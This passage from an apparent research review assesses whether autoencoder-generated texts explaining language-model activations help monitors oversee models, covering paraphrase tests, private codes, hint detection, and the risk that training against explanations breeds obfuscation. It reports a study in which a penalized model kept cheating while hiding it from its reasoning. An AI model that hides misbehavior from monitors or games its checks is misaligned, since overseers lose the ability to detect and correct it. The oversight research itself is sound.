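A language model that read Qwen's autoencoder texts scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, so its gain was 0.052/0.437, or about 12%. The table shows the gains for Qwen in percent. In the last column, a paraphrase replaced the true account so that a monitor could not recognize the original wording.

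| Evidence and how the monitor read it | Original account | Paraphrased account |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, language model | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Autoencoder text, language model | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Autoencoder text, its own reconstructor | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Autoencoder text, Gemma's reconstructor | 18.1 | 7.3 |
| Activation, linear probe | 17.3 | 4.9 |

The linear probe was trained to predict the general content of a conversation from the activation. With paraphrased accounts, only the two language-model monitors did significantly better than their floors. On Gemma's texts, the language model gained about 25%. The texts gave little help in judging which claims about a conversation were true, but much more in deciding which of several conversations an account described. On that second task, the same monitor gained 73% for Qwen with the original wording.

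The comparison with the transcript makes the autoencoders look worse than they are. The transcript contains the whole conversation, while each text described one activation near its end, and that activation may not have contained the relevant details. The linear probe's low result is consistent with this. The researcher had also used a model reading the transcript to filter the rivals, which made the task easier for a monitor with the transcript. An overseer who has the transcript also doesn't need an autoencoder to find out what the user asked for. The result is still discouraging, because claims that anyone can check against a transcript should be the easy case.

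A private code could explain the poor results if the texts carried information that only the autoencoder's own reconstructor could decode. In the table, the reconstructors turned each text and each account into vectors and ranked the accounts by similarity. Gemma's reconstructor did as well on Qwen's texts as Qwen's own, though it had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, so those texts showed no sign of a private code. On Gemma's texts, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12.2 points more than Qwen's with the original accounts, which suggests some private conventions. The difference reversed with paraphrased accounts, and it is unclear why. Since both autoencoders failed to separate true accounts from false ones, Denamganaï concluded that private conventions did not cause the poor results.

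### Did the hint cause the answer?

An autoencoder would be most useful for facts that the transcript does not settle. Denamganaï tested one such fact by asking a monitor to decide whether a hint had caused a model's answer. The models answered each multiple-choice question without written reasoning, first with no hint and then with hints such as a professor's opinion or an answer obtained through unauthorized access. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had caused its answer. In matching control cases, the hint named the option the model had already chosen without it. Both kinds of transcript show a hint followed by the hinted letter.

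A monitor could do well just by knowing the right answers, because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on cases where every hint was wrong. No monitor that read the texts gained more than 8% on any version of the test, for either model. The 1,095 texts described the question, its topic and the moment of answering, and none mentioned a hint.

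The activations did contain the information. A linear probe trained to separate the two kinds of case did so with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the token position tested, the autoencoder left out a fact that a simple probe could recover and that an overseer would clearly want to know. The experiment covered only that position, and the texts at other tokens might have mentioned the hint.

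Bazzani and Mossing's test with the misleading square had a similar result, and they suspected that activations contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. They cited *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether explanations help predict the effects of editing a prompt. For example, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether a model misstated the function's range. The paper counts a claim that an edit matters as true if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted the outcomes no better than agents that read only the transcript. But Denamganaï's probe shows that, at least for hints, missing information in the activation does not fully account for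 such results.

### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying a state and describing it gives a more general reason to expect such gaps. Suppose a text describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the activation from the reference to "sorry" alone. The claim about softening bad news improves the score only if its wording moves the reconstruction closer, and a false claim in similar words would do the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test doesn't resolve this, because it covered only claims about the passage, not claims about what the model was doing.

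Interventions can refute claims of that second kind. Researchers found a feature for "Texas" that was active when Claude Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, the replacement would probably have changed nothing.

Anthropic's researchers advise users to treat the texts as hypotheses and check them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where people need it least. A developer can search training data for the cause of a language switch, but nobody has an independent record of whether a released model is deceiving its users. This is a serious problem for certification, but some checks are still possible. A hidden goal that affects behavior should lead to testable predictions, and Šekrst and Geld suggest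 a method that could test some of them. A researcher edits the claim about the goal, as in the experiment with "rabbit" and "mouse", and observes whether the model's behavior changes as the claim predicts. This method can't test a goal that has no effect under the conditions a researcher can create.

They also recommend reporting claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and requiring stronger checks when a mistake would be more serious. They would assume that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often as checkable ones. This is a sensible precaution, though uncheckable claims are not necessarily less accurate.

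### Training a model against its explanations

A developer who finds alarming explanations may be tempted to train the model until they disappear. This training can remove the problem or just its signs in the explanation, and an objective that depends only on the explanation rewards both equally. Freezing the decoder no longer prevents co-adaptation in this case, because the model being explained is adapting to the explainer.

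Written reasoning provides a precedent. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalized a model when its reasoning showed that it was cheating on tasks. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model kept cheating but stopped showing it in its reasoning.

Activations can also become less readable when nobody is trying to suppress a particular explanation. In small artificial experiments, Dingeto trained models to make their activations more similar to the reconstructions. The training removed information that a probe had previously been able to read, and newly trained probes could not recover it, even though the training should have made the explanations more accurate. The models still predicted text as well as before. The reconstructions had always left out some of the information in the activations,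 and the training erased part of what they left out.

Ordinary further training causes a milder problem. Dingeto's probes fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, although the information was still there. A linear adjustment fitted to activations from before and after the training restored their accuracy. An overseer therefore has to recalibrate or retrain an explainer as the model changes. Otherwise, a growing number of the explainer's errors may look like a change in the model.

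Training can also make a model easier to read. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the model's training and rewards activations that let them predict chosen facts. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, a separately trained probe scored true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. When an adversary edited the texts to make false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe's AUC was 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it. The autoencoder improved less, and a new verbalizer stated the chosen facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. The method also requires the developer to choose the facts in advance, which is hard to do for a goal nobody has thought of.

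A developer can reduce these risks by keeping at least one explainer out of training and using it only for the final assessment. Even this explainer loses some independence if the developer repeatedly discards model versions it flags, because that also selects for models it does not flag.

### Choosing checks

Each type of failure calls for a different check, and every check has limits.

| Check | Failure it can expose | What passing leaves unproved |
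|---|---|---|
| Give the explanation to an independent decoder | A private code between explainer and decoder | That the explanation is true, or that it does not rely on an artifact both decoders respond to |
| Rewrite the explanation without changing its meaning | Information hidden in wording, order or faint detail | That the choice of content carries no code, or that the content is true |
| Test the claim on natural inputs | An artifact that works only on masked, optimized or patched inputs | That the model responds in the same way to rare inputs |
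| Test a prediction with another method | A claim that does not fit the model's behavior | The explanation's other claims, or that no rival account makes the same prediction |

An independent decoder works well against private codes. In Dingeto's artificial setting, where the true facts were known exactly, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed such codes in all five standard runs, using false statements that the reconstruction depended on. With their own reconstructor, 53% to 89% of the statements carrying codes affected the reconstruction, compared with only 8% to 23% with an independent one. True statements kept their effect. EVAL-X applies the same idea to feature selectors. But Qwen's autoencoder passed Denamganaï's version of the independent-decoder check and still did little to help monitors recognize the true account.

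Checking an explanation by rewriting it, such as by paraphrasing a text or compressing an image, takes fewer resources because it needs no second decoder. The Claude autoencoders passed this check even though their explanations contained many false claims, because a good paraphrase of a false claim is also false.

Checking an explanation against natural inputs is most useful for masks, optimized images and patched activations, where the search may have pushed the network outside its normal range. One such check used photographs of real people to test the smile classifier's counterfactuals. A limited set of natural inputs may leave some pathways inactive, so this check reveals more about a model's ordinary behavior than about what it might do in an unusual situation.

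An explanation has the strongest support when another method confirms a prediction based on it, as happened with the faulty training data, the most convincing result from Anthropic's audits. The prediction should also differ from those of rival accounts. For example, if a text suggests that a model believes it is being tested, researchers could try realistic prompts that differ only in whether they reveal a test, and compare them with artificial-looking prompts that describe real use. If the text reflects the model's belief, it should vary with the evidence of a test rather than how artificial the prompt looks.

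Certification would also require an estimate of how often the whole procedure misses a real problem. Researchers can estimate this by planting many different problems in models and counting how many an auditor finds without knowing what to look for. The Haiku 3.5 experiment did this for one planted goal, and the result depended on the choice of layer. Even a low miss rate would apply only to problems similar to the planted ones. A goal that emerged during ordinary training might leave different traces in the activations.
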